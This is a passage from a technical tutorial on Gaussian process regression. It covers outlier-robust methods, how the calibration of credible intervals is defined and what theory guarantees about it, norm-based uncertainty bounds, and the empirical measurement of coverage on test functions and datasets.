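An outlier is a different problem, because it can occur at any input. Suppose the second measurement in the running example is 11.0 instead of 1.0, perhaps because someone typed an extra digit. The posterior mean at input 0.5 jumps from 0.78 to 5.95. The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, so it stays at 0.087, and the 95% range for the function becomes 5.37 to 6.53.

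The second measurement, 11.0, is more than 12 standard deviations above the model's prediction from the first, but conditioning gives it the same weight as any other value. Each extra unit in the second measurement moves the prediction by another 0.517, with no limit.

Refitting the hyperparameters helps only a little. Rescaling the signal and noise variances by the common factor that maximizes the marginal likelihood makes the error bars 8.7 times as wide everywhere. The range at input 0.5 is then 0.92 to 10.97, which still excludes the original prediction of 0.78.

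A learned noise function does not solve the problem of outliers either. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) measure the effect of an outlier by the divergence between the posteriors with and without it. For a standard Gaussian process, this divergence grows with the square of the outlier's error. They show that it remains unbounded when the noise depends only on the input, because limiting it requires giving a measurement less weight as its value becomes more extreme.

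### Student-t noise and Student-t processes

The traditional remedy is to assume that the noise follows a **Student-t distribution**, which resembles a Gaussian but gives large errors much more probability. We can see the effect from how strongly a measurement pulls the function towards itself, which is the slope of its log density. For a residual $e$, the pull is

$$\frac{e}{s_n^2} \text{ for Gaussian noise,} \qquad \frac{(d + 1)\,e}{d\,s^2 + e^2} \text{ for Student-t noise}$$

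where $d$ is the number of degrees of freedom (lower values give heavier tails) and $s$ sets the scale. With $d = 4$ and $s^2 = s_n^2 = 0.1$, a residual of 0.2 has a pull of 2.0 under Gaussian noise and 2.3 under Student-t noise. For a residual of 10, the pulls are 100 and 0.5. The Student-t model almost ignores the outlier.

With Student-t noise, the posterior has no closed form. A Gaussian prior multiplied by Student-t densities is not Gaussian, and it can have several peaks, for example one for functions that pass close to an odd measurement and one for functions that do not. Programs have to approximate the posterior or sample from it.

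A **Student-t process** changes the prior over functions instead. One way to construct it is to let an unknown factor multiply both the signal variance and the noise variance, and to average over that factor. With $C = K + s_n^2 I$ and $d$ greater than 2, the posterior mean stays the same and the posterior variance becomes

$$v(x_*) \times \frac{d - 2 + y^T C^{-1} y}{d - 2 + n}$$

The fraction is above 1 when the data are more surprising than expected under the model, and below 1 when they are less surprising. The variance now depends on the observed values, but they scale it by the same factor at every input. The outlier still has its full effect on the mean.

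This closed form requires the noise to share the unknown factor. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues, 2025) lists Student-t process priors on the function itself among the methods that need approximations.

### A robust method with a closed form

Altamirano and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise model but change how the posterior uses each measurement. In place of the usual likelihood, they use a loss that gives less weight to measurements far from the prior mean $\mu(x)$. This loss is quadratic in the function values, so the posterior is still Gaussian. With the weights they recommend, the noise variance of measurement $i$ becomes

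$$s_n^2 \left(1 + \frac{(y_i - \mu(x_i))^2}{c^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is a threshold beyond which the method increasingly treats a measurement as an outlier. The formula for the mean also shifts each measurement slightly, by at most $s_n^2/c$.

The table compares the methods at input 0.5 as the second measurement changes. Each cell gives the posterior mean and then the posterior variance. The Student-t process uses $d = 5$, and the robust method uses $c = 1$.

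| Second measurement | Standard | Student-t process | Robust closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78, 0.087 | 0.78, 0.068 | 0.82, 0.118 |
| 11 | 5.95, 0.087 | 5.95, 2.68 | 0.79, 0.295 |
| 101 | 52.5, 0.087 | 52.5, 231 | 0.50, 0.308 |

With the robust method, the outlier of 11 barely affects the mean, and the variance rises to about what it would be with only the measurement at input 0. But the method also widens the error bars when both measurements are good, because 1.0 is some distance from the prior mean of zero.

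Altamirano and colleagues tested it on four datasets after turning 10% of the observations into outliers. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 train–test splits for two of the datasets, a synthetic function and the Boston housing data. "Downward" outliers all have negative shifts, while "random" outliers can have positive or negative shifts.

| Data | Standard | Robust closed form | Student-t noise |
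|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no outliers | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Synthetic, downward | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Boston, no outliers | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Boston, downward | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Boston, random | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The robust method did better than the Student-t noise model on both datasets when the outliers were all in the same direction, because Student-t noise is symmetric. On the Boston data with random outliers, the robust method was hardly better than the standard method. Its main advantage over the Student-t model is speed. It trained on the Boston data in 5.1 seconds, compared with 30.7 for the Student-t model and 1.9 for the standard method.

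These errors concern only the posterior mean. In *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes*, Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the original work did not study the quality of the error bars, and they show cases where the intervals have the wrong coverage. The recommended method for choosing $c$ uses the expected share of outliers, and in one of their simulations it gave a poor value even with the true share.

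The method can also fail because it depends on the prior mean. In April 2013, hackers falsely reported explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the Dow Jones index fell sharply for a few minutes. In the original paper, the robust method ignored the crash. Laplante and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average of two days of data as the prior mean. That average happened to be close to the crash values, so the method treated the outliers as reliable data and did worse than a standard Gaussian process.

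For data that arrive in time order, they compare each measurement with its prediction from the earlier ones and set $c$ to the standard deviation of that prediction. On 46,800 price records with an artificial crash, this reduced the typical error near the crash from 0.54 to 0.145. Three approximations with Student-t noise had errors of 0.15 to 0.17 but took about three times as long. In a simulation with 5% outliers, the coverage was also more reliable than with the original method.

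Other researchers have extended the same closed form. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) uses it to search for a function's maximum when some measurements may be arbitrarily wrong. Rooijakkers and colleagues adapt it to model several related functions together, since an outlier in one can distort predictions for the others. In their example, one bad reading in a drug test pulls the predicted response curves of cancer cell lines above the measured values.

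*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) also keeps a closed form, but gives every measurement its own noise variance and repeatedly sets it to the expected squared residual. In the running example, two updates raise the outlier's noise variance from 0.1 to 2.0 and then to 62. Each variance applies only to its own measurement, so an interval for a measurement at a new input still needs a noise function or a typical noise level.

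## In what sense are Gaussian process intervals calibrated?

If the function is a draw from the prior, the noise is Gaussian with variance $s_n^2$, and the user knows the hyperparameters, then the intervals have exactly their nominal coverage. But a real function is usually fixed, not drawn from the prior, and the guarantees for a fixed function are much weaker.

### The exact guarantee

Most of the proof is already in place. We wrote the function value at a test input as $f(x_*) = w^T y + r$, where $w^T y$ is the posterior mean and the remainder $r$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v(x_*)$, independent of the measurements. A new measurement adds its own error $\varepsilon_*$, so

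$$y_* - m(x_*) = r + \varepsilon_*$$

Both terms are Gaussian, and they are independent of each other and of the data. Their sum has variance $v(x_*) + s_n^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the **standardized residual**:

$$z = \frac{y_* - m(x_*)}{\sqrt{v(x_*) + s_n^2}}$$

The standardized prediction error has a standard normal distribution whatever the data were, so the 95% interval contains the new measurement with probability 0.95. The same argument without $\varepsilon_*$ gives an interval for the function value. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) state this version for exact measurements in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*.

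A fully Bayesian treatment has a similar guarantee. If the hyperparameters come from the user's prior and the function comes from the Gaussian process they define, the middle 95% of the averaged predictive distribution contains the true value with probability 0.95.

Plugging in estimated hyperparameters breaks the guarantee, and in one case we can calculate how much coverage changes. Suppose the model is right and the only unknown hyperparameter is a common factor that multiplies the signal and noise variances. The maximum likelihood estimate of this factor depends only on $y$, and $z$ is independent of $y$, so the residual divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student-t distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. A nominal 95% interval covers 81% of new measurements when $n = 2$, 92% when $n = 10$ and 94.7% when $n = 100$.

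A wrong model can make calibration far worse. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, study a different Bayesian method, which simulates future data from a predictive model and calculates the quantity of interest from those data. They prove that, even in very simple examples, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero if the predictive model misses relevant features of the real process.

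### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee fixes the data and averages over the functions that could have produced them, weighted by the prior. Someone interested in one particular function may instead want to fix that function, repeat the measurements with new errors, and count how often the interval contains the true value. Statisticians call an interval with 95% posterior probability a 95% credible interval, and one that contains the true value in at least 95% of these repetitions, for every function under consideration, a 95% confidence interval.

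In the running example, the posterior mean at input 0.5 is $0.517\,(y_1 + y_2)$. For a fixed function, only the two measurement errors are random, and they give the posterior mean a standard deviation of 0.23. The interval for the function value always extends 0.58 on either side of the posterior mean. The table gives its coverage for three functions that equal zero at inputs 0 and 1.

| Function | Value at 0.5 | Coverage at 0.5 |
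|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 98.8% |
| $0.5\sin(\pi x)$ | 0.5 | 63% |
| $\sin(\pi x)$ | 1 | 3.4% |

The measurements have the same distribution for all three functions, so no analysis of these data could tell them apart. The prior makes the last two unlikely. Under the prior, the gap between $f(0.5)$ and $0.517\,(f(0) + f(1))$ has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the probability of a gap of at least 0.5 is 0.7%, and that of a gap of at least 1 is about one in 19 million. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%, but this does not ensure 95% coverage when the function is $\sin(\pi x)$.

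When a given function is measured exactly at fixed inputs, nothing is random. The interval at input 0.5 either contains the function's value there or doesn't, and repeating the measurements gives the same result every time.

### One input, many inputs or the whole curve

So far, "coverage" has meant coverage at a single input. A weaker requirement is that coverage averaged over many inputs be 95%. Grace Wahba studied intervals of this kind in 1983 for smoothing splines, a close relative of Gaussian process regression. Most early theoretical results on credible sets for functions were discouraging. In *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) name Wahba's work as an exception that gave encouraging simulations and heuristic arguments.

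Average coverage can be good because intervals that are too wide at some inputs can offset intervals that are too narrow at others. Suppose the posterior variance is 1 at every input, and measurement noise accounts for 0.7 of it. The fit has no systematic error at 80% of the inputs, but at the other 20%, around sharp peaks, it is too low by 1.22. The average squared systematic error is then about 0.3, which matches the rest of the posterior variance. The 95% intervals cover the function 98% of the time away from the peaks but only 81% of the time at them, where they miss about four times as often as they should. The average coverage is still 94.7%.

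Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, points out another problem with averaging over only the measured inputs, as Douglas Nychka's 1988 definition does. If the measurements are exact, the curve passes through them, so the average is always 100%. People who work with computer simulations instead use the share of the whole input region where the interval contains the function, which they can estimate by testing random inputs. Wang finds this share hard to analyse mathematically because the set of covered inputs can have an irregular shape.

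The shaded 95% band on a plot generally has less than a 95% chance of containing the entire curve, because this is a stricter requirement than containing the value at any single input. If the values at ten inputs are almost independent, a correct model's 95% intervals contain all ten only 60% of the time. With 100 such inputs, the figure is 0.6%. To contain all the values with 95% probability, the intervals would have to extend 2.80 standard deviations each way for ten inputs and 3.47 for 100. Neighbouring function values are usually correlated, so the width needed in practice depends on how many length-scales the region contains.

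Many theorems use another definition of calibration, based on whether the true function lies in a ball around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Distance here means the average squared difference between two curves. Ghosal (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets"*, notes that such balls are hard to visualise as bands, and that closeness in this sense does not imply closeness at any particular input. A function with a tall, narrow peak can be inside the ball even if the posterior mean misses the peak.

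### A prior that is too smooth

To analyse a fixed function, theorists often replace regression with a simpler problem called the white noise model. They write the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with unknown coefficients $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, and assume we observe each coefficient with independent Gaussian noise of variance $1/n$. A larger $n$ corresponds to more data.

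Szabó and colleagues give coefficient $i$ a Gaussian prior with variance $i^{-1-2p}$, where a larger $p$ means a smoother function. The posterior mean multiplies observed coefficient $i$ by

$$\frac{n}{n + i^{1+2p}}$$

This is the earlier shrinkage factor $\lambda/(\lambda + s_n^2)$, with noise variance $1/n$. For $p = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, it is 0.5 at the tenth wave and 0.11 at the twentieth, so the estimate mostly omits the faster waves.

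The omitted waves cause a systematic error, and the posterior variance allows for as much of it as a typical prior draw would produce. In this example, the total posterior variance is about 0.012, and the squared systematic error for a typical prior draw is 0.004. If the true squared coefficients are $i^{-2}$ instead of $i^{-3}$, the function is rougher than a typical prior draw. The squared systematic error is then about 0.08, seven times the posterior variance, and the credible ball almost never contains the function.

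More data does not help if the prior stays the same. If the true squared coefficients are $i^{-1-2q}$ with $q$ less than $p$, the ratio of the squared systematic error to the posterior variance grows as $n^{2(p-q)/(1+2p)}$. With $p = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a thousandfold increase in $n$ makes the ratio ten times larger.

If the prior is rougher than the function, the ratio shrinks and coverage is good. Szabó and colleagues explain that deliberately choosing a rough prior is still unattractive, because it makes the estimate less accurate and because users don't know the true smoothness, so they can't know how rough the prior needs to be.

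### Estimating the smoothness from the data

In practice, people estimate the smoothness, for example by maximising the marginal likelihood. Szabó and colleagues prove that this works for functions with a **polished tail**. These are functions for which some constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho$ satisfy

$$\theta_N^2 + \theta_{N+1}^2 + \cdots \;\le\; L_0\left(\theta_N^2 + \cdots + \theta_{\rho N}^2\right) \quad \text{whenever } N \ge N_0$$

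The left side is the total squared size of all the waves from number $N$ upwards. The right side includes only a block of them, such as those from $N$ to $2N$. The condition requires this block to make up at least a fixed share of the total. If the squared coefficients are $i^{-3}$, for example, the block from $N$ to $2N$ contains about three quarters of the total. The waves we can barely detect then indicate how large the undetectable ones are.

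For these functions, the credible ball, once scaled by a constant factor, contains the truth with a probability that tends to 1, and its size is close to the best possible. The factor may have to be greater than 1, so the theorem shows that the size of the uncertainty is right to within a constant, but not that a nominal 95% ball covers the truth 95% of the time.

Szabó and colleagues also construct functions, with long gaps in their coefficients, for which the method fails. For example, a function might have waves 1 to 10, none from 11 to 1,000, and more from 1,001 onwards. With a moderate amount of data, the waves from 1,001 onwards are undetectable, so the function looks very smooth and the fitted ball is too small. With enough data to detect the later waves, the fit improves. But their functions have infinitely many such gaps, so the failure returns at larger and larger values of $n$,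 even if the ball is enlarged by any constant factor.

Szabó and colleagues argue that functions without polished tails are exceptional, because excluding them does not make estimation substantially easier and because a draw from any of the priors has a polished tail with probability 1. The second argument will persuade only people who already accept one of the priors. Szabó and colleagues also acknowledge that changing a function's coefficients far out in the tail can turn any function into one of these exceptions while hardly changing its values.

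*Asymptotic Frequentist Coverage Properties of Bayesian Credible Sets for Sieve Priors* (Rousseau and Szabó, 2016) extends the result to regression, classification and density estimation. Its priors use a finite number of terms, which the data help determine, so they exclude most common Gaussian process kernels. Ghosal proves coverage for bands around the whole curve when the smoothness is known and the bands are widened by a constant, but gives only a heuristic argument for the case where the smoothness is estimated.

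### Why no method can be right for every function

Bad functions also arise for methods other than Gaussian processes. Ideally, a method would produce sets that are both honest and adaptive. Honest sets contain the truth at least 95% of the time for every function of every smoothness considered. Adaptive sets are smaller for smoother functions and close to the smallest size possible at each level of smoothness. Mark Low and others showed that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can achieve both in general.

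We can see why in the white noise model with $n = 10{,}000$. Suppose a smooth function has only ten nonzero coefficients. Someone who knew this could estimate it with a typical error of about 0.03, the square root of $10/10{,}000$. Adding 10,000 faster waves, each with a coefficient of 0.001 and an unknown sign, moves the function by a distance of 0.1.

Each new coefficient is ten times smaller than its noise, so we would have to look for all of them together. A natural test is to sum the squares of the 10,000 observed coefficients. The extra waves raise this sum by 0.01 on average, but noise alone gives it a standard deviation of 0.014, so we can't reliably tell whether the waves are there. A ball with a radius of about 0.03 would suit the smooth function but miss the rough one, and a ball large enough for both would be unnecessarily large for the smooth one.

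Balls of this kind are a partial exception. Szabó and colleagues cite results showing that these balls can be honest and still adapt to functions up to twice as smooth as the roughest ones considered. But the user must know the smoothness of those roughest functions and a limit on their size, which makes the exception "somewhat theoretical".

Honest uncertainty intervals therefore depend on an assumption about details that we can't determine from the data. The polished tail condition is a fairly mild assumption of this kind.

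### The squared exponential kernel

Even a polished tail is not enough to ensure calibration for the most popular kernel, the squared exponential. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, study a prior close to the squared exponential one. Coefficient $i$ has prior variance $e^{-i/a}/a$. The scaling parameter $a$ rises as the length-scale falls, and they estimate it by maximising the marginal likelihood.

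A function is self-similar if its squared coefficients stay between two multiples of $i^{-1-2q}$. Such functions are well behaved, with polished tails and no gaps. For every one of them, the coverage of the credible ball tends to zero as $n$ grows, even if the ball is enlarged by a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

The prior variances fall exponentially, much faster than the true squared coefficients. With the fitted $a$, the estimate omits too many fast waves, and the squared size of the omitted waves exceeds the posterior variance by a factor of order $\log n$. In theory, the error therefore outgrows the interval width only slowly, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is 2.6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 3.7 for a million.

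Hadji and Szabó prove that two corrections work. One multiplies the ball's radius by a constant times $\log n$. The other multiplies the fitted $a$ by $\log n$, which makes the fit rougher, and then enlarges the ball by a constant factor. Enlarging the ball by a constant factor alone is enough for functions whose coefficients fall exponentially, a much smaller class that suits the squared exponential prior.

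They also tested ordinary regression, with noise variance 0.5 and random inputs between 0 and 1. The true function had coefficients $i^{-3/2}\cos(i)$ and its highest point at input 0.3188. They fitted the noise variance as well as the kernel. The table gives the share of 100 repetitions in which the 95% interval at one input contained the function value.

| Method | Measurements | Input 0.25 | Input 0.3188 | Input 0.75 | Average width |
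|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Intervals multiplied by log n | 100 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.82 |
| Intervals multiplied by log n | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fitted scaling multiplied by log n | 100 | 98% | 35% | 99% | 0.75 |
| Fitted scaling multiplied by log n | 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

With the standard method, more data made coverage worse at input 0.25, because the intervals shrank faster than the error. At the peak, the intervals almost never contained the function. The first correction covered everything, but its intervals with 1,000 measurements were about seven times as wide as the standard ones with the same data, and three times as wide as the standard ones with only 100 measurements. The second correction gave much narrower intervals, but they missed the peak at least 45% of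 the time at every sample size tested, so "restores coverage" overstates what it does in small samples.

A Matérn kernel is the more natural remedy because its prior variances decrease as a power of the frequency. In Hadji and Szabó's plots, it captured the same function better than the standard squared exponential fit, but they left it out of the coverage counts because the computation took too long. The electronic filter problem also supports using a Matérn kernel, since the squared exponential kernel had much lower coverage there.

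### Exact measurements with a fitted scale

The theory relevant to deterministic simulations assumes noise-free measurements. Karvonen and colleagues take a fixed function, measure it exactly at more and more inputs, and ask whether the error shrinks more slowly than the interval. They hold the kernel's length-scale and smoothness fixed and estimate only its overall scale.

Two earlier facts give their main result. First, if the function has norm $\|f\|$ in the kernel's function space, the error at $x$ is at most $\|f\|\sqrt{v(x)}$, where $v(x)$ is the posterior variance before scaling. Second, the fitted variance factor is $y^T K^{-1} y / n$, and $y^T K^{-1} y$ is the squared norm of the interpolating curve. This curve has the lowest norm of all functions that pass through the data, so its norm can't exceed $\|f\|$. The half-width of the fitted 95% interval is therefore at most

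$$1.96\,\frac{\|f\|}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{v(x)}$$

The limit on the error does not contain the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. So once the curve's norm is close to the function's, the error can be at most about $\sqrt{n}/1.96$ times the half-width, which is about 5 times with 100 measurements and 51 times with 10,000. Karvonen and colleagues describe the intervals as "slowly" overconfident at worst.

A factor of 51 would make the intervals useless, but it is only an upper limit. A sharper version of the error limit replaces $\|f\|$ with the norm of the difference between the function and the curve, and this norm tends to zero as measurements fill the region. Numerical tests also suggest that the limit is not tight. For some especially smooth functions, the intervals even become too wide relative to the error.

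Fitting the scale also gives some protection against a wrong choice of smoothness. With Matérn kernels, the fitted scale rises if the function is rougher than prior draws and falls if it is smoother. Karvonen and colleagues find that the intervals are then at most about $\sqrt{n}$ times too narrow, whereas with a fixed scale they can be much worse. Their results don't cover the case where the length-scale is fitted too, as most users do.

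Wang proves a complementary negative result for functions in a Matérn kernel's function space. If the fitted intervals were reliable, the ratio of error to interval width would stay below some constant, however many measurements were taken. But no constant works for all functions with norm at most 1, if the average over inputs gives enough weight to large misses. With noisy data, a user who fits the variance in this way must give up either reliable intervals or the best possible rate of convergence. Both results concern the worst function in a large class, so they rule out a general guarantee but do not predict failure for a typical function.

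### Intervals from a limit on the function's norm

A different approach drops the prior over functions and assumes that the function's norm is at most a known number $B$. For a fixed function, the error of the posterior mean has a systematic part and a noise part:

$$f(x_*) - m(x_*) = \left(f(x_*) - w^T f(X)\right) - w^T \varepsilon$$

The systematic part is at most $B$ times the standard deviation it would have under the prior. At input 0.5 in the running example, this bound is $0.18B$. The noise part has a standard deviation of 0.23, so it is within ±0.45 with probability 95%. An interval of $\pm(0.18B + 0.45)$ therefore contains $f(0.5)$ at least 95% of the time for every function with norm at most $B$.

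This simple interval is valid at one input, with measurement locations chosen in advance. An algorithm that searches for a function's maximum needs more, because it uses earlier results to choose where to measure next and compares all the inputs at once. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|f(x) - m(x)| \le \beta \sqrt{v(x)}, \qquad \beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

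at every input $x$ and after every number of measurements $n$. $R$ limits how large the noise tends to be, and for Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation. The **maximum information gain** $\gamma_n$ is the largest mutual information that $n$ noisy measurements could have with the function, over all choices of inputs. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018) credits this quantity to Srinivas and colleagues, who introduced it to analyse such search algorithms. Chowdhury and Gopalan calculate $m$, $v$ and $\gamma_n$ with a noise variance slightly above 1, whatever the real noise variance is.

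The table gives both kinds of 95% interval at input 0.5 in the running example, for a function defined between inputs 0 and 4. The usual posterior interval is ±0.58.

| Norm limit B | One input, locations fixed in advance | All inputs, locations chosen along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.64 | ±1.25 |
| 2 | ±0.82 | ±1.88 |
| 5 | ±1.37 | ±3.79 |

A norm of at most $B$ already implies that the function stays between $-B$ and $B$, so the intervals in the last column add little information with only two measurements. They narrow as $v(x)$ falls, but $\gamma_n$ grows with the amount of data and partly offsets this narrowing.

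Theorists have long asked whether the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ is necessary. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) proves a lower limit on the width of such intervals at a single input chosen in advance, for a specially constructed kernel whose information gain grows like a power of $n$. This suggests that, for at least some kernels, choosing measurements as results come in requires wider intervals, even at a single input. Several search algorithms avoid this by collecting data in batches or stages, which lets them use the narrower intervals that hold when measurement locations are fixed in advance.

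In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) report that the existing rigorous bounds are too conservative for applications such as safe control of machines. Practitioners often replace them with a multiplier chosen for convenience, which removes the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues derive much narrower bounds that users can calculate directly, and show that certain errors in the model weaken these bounds only gradually.

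Other assumptions can give narrower bounds still. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* assumes a strict limit on every measurement error and calculates the highest and lowest values that any function consistent with the data and the norm limit could take. In one test with measurements on a grid, this 2021 paper reports an average distance of 20 between its upper and lower bounds, compared with 1,090 for a Gaussian process bound. Doubling the assumed norm limit increased these distances to 24 and 2,158.

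All these bounds require a value for $B$, and Wang notes that we can't always expect to know it. The data give only a lower limit. In the running example, any function that passes exactly through 0.5 and 1.0 has a norm of at least 1.01, but adding fast waves that are zero at both inputs could make the norm as large as we like. If we choose a $B$ that is too small, we can still compute the bound, but it is no longer guaranteed to hold.

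For the squared exponential kernel, there may be no correct finite bound on the function's norm. On an interval, the kernel's function space contains no polynomial except zero, so even the constant function $f(x) = 1$ has an infinite norm. Matérn kernels don't have this problem, since every function with enough derivatives has a finite norm on a bounded interval.

For both of these kernels, draws from the prior also have an infinite norm with probability 1. The exact guarantee and the norm-based one therefore apply to almost entirely separate sets of functions. A user who assumes a finite $B$ is assuming that the function is smoother than a typical draw from the prior, which is a different assumption from the Gaussian process one, not a weaker version of it.

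## How often do the intervals cover in tests, and how can they be corrected?

We can't verify either of these assumptions from the data alone. But we can fit a model to part of the data, predict the rest, and count how often the intervals contain the held-out values. We can also use the errors on the held-out values to correct the intervals.

### Measuring calibration on held-out data

**Empirical coverage**, the coverage measured on held-out cases, is an estimate, and a rough one if the test set is small. Even if a model is exactly right, its 95% intervals may contain anywhere from 91% to 99% of 100 independent test cases. With 1,500 test cases, the usual range is 94% to 96%.

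Intervals can have good coverage at one level and poor coverage at another. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, simulated measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but raised it to 1 for a random 10% of them. The 90%, 95% and 99% intervals from a Gaussian process with fitted hyperparameters covered 91.5%, 94.8% and 97.4% of new measurements. Checking only the 95% intervals would not have revealed that the 99% intervals failed 2.6 times as often as they should.

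In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Aurélien Pion and Emmanuel Vazquez describe several ways to check coverage at all levels together. One is the integrated absolute error, the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 1. If a Gaussian model's standard deviations are half what they should be, this average gap is 20 percentage points.

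Another check uses the **probability integral transform** (PIT) of each observed value, which is the probability the model assigned to values at or below it. At input 0.5 in the running example, the prediction for a new measurement has mean 0.776 and standard deviation 0.43, so a measurement of 1.2 has a PIT of 0.84. If the model is calibrated, all PIT values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and their histogram is flat. The table shows what other histogram shapes indicate when the errors are Gaussian.

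| Histogram | Cause | PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | calibrated model | 20% |
| U-shaped | error bars half the right width | 52% |
| Hump in the middle | error bars twice the right width | 1% |
| Rising to the right | predictions too low by one standard deviation | 40%, nearly all above 0.9 |

Pion and Vazquez summarise the histogram with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the share of PIT values below a number and that number. It is 0 for a flat histogram and 0.16 when the error bars are half the right width.

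A quicker check is the root mean square of the standardized residuals, which should be close to 1. If it is 2, the errors are typically twice as large as predicted. However, a few large errors can dominate it. If 99 standardized residuals have an average square of 1 and the hundredth residual is 10, the result is 1.41, but making every error bar 41% wider would make them too wide for most of the data.

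### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose we ignored both measurements in the running example and always predicted a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.1, the prior values for a new measurement. Averaged over functions from the prior, the 95% intervals would contain exactly 95% of new measurements, and the PIT histogram would be flat. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because they would be the same at every input. With real data, always predicting the average and spread of past outputs would give much the same result.

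Pion and Vazquez give a stranger example. The true function is zero everywhere, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model predicts it with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from −1.96 at input 0.025, through 0 at input 0.5, to 1.96 at input 0.975. Its 95% intervals contain zero at exactly the inputs between 0.025 and 0.975, which are 95% of the test inputs. Coverage is also correct at every other level, even though the model predicts a steep curve for a constant function.

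We therefore also need scores that reward narrow predictions. A **proper scoring rule** is a score whose expected value is best when the predictive distribution is the true one, so exaggerating or understating the uncertainty can't improve it. The negative log predictive density, which we used earlier, is one such rule. Another is the **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|Y - y| - \frac{1}{2}E|Y - Y'|$$

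Here $y$ is the observed value, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. If the model predicts a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error. Lower is better for both scores. The table gives their averages at input 0.5 in the running example, assuming the prior and noise model are right.

| Prediction | Coverage | 95% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
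| Uses both measurements | 95% | ±0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the measurements | 95% | ±2.06 | 1.47 | 0.59 |

The log score penalizes large errors more heavily than the CRPS does. For a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for an error of 10 is 36 times the penalty for an error of 1 under the log score, but only 16 times under the CRPS. A few outliers can therefore determine which model has the better log score.

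### Coverage in tests

Pion and Vazquez fitted a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel to 150 noise-free values of the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function with two inputs, and tested it at 1,500 other inputs. The hyperparameters with the highest marginal likelihood gave accurate predictions, but the PIT values were far from evenly spread.

Different hyperparameters would not have solved the problem. In an earlier experiment with the same function, reported in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, Pion and Vazquez tried a large random sample of hyperparameter settings, and none brought the integrated absolute error on the test data to zero. A likely reason is that the standardized residuals did not follow a Gaussian distribution. When Pion and Vazquez fitted the function with only 40 points, the frequencies of very large residuals clearly differed from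 those of a Gaussian.

They also fitted six test functions with 20 points per input dimension and averaged the coverage over 100 repetitions. Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 88% of test values for the Goldstein–Price function to 100% for the Branin function. The same method can therefore give intervals that are too narrow for one smooth function and much too wide for another.

Papadopoulos measured coverage on four small, noisy datasets, using a squared exponential kernel with hyperparameters chosen by maximum likelihood. The coverage figures come from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set.

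| Dataset | Cases | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Car fuel consumption | 392 | 91.5% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Computer processors | 209 | 87.4% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Servo mechanism | 167 | 91.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% |

On three of the four datasets, the 90% intervals are slightly too wide and the 99% intervals are too narrow, as we would expect if most errors are small but a few are much larger than a Gaussian would make likely. Changing the kernel hardly helped. With each of five kernels, the 95% intervals for the processor data covered between 90.6% and 91.4% of the test values.

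Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, found the opposite problem, intervals that were too wide, on some of the same data. Their calibration error, based on the squared gaps between nominal and observed probabilities at 21 levels, was 0.041 for the plain Gaussian process on the Boston data. If this is an average over the levels, it is about what a Gaussian model would get if its standard deviations were five times too large. Recalibration reduced the average width of the 95% intervals from 7.4 to 1.4, which supports this reading.

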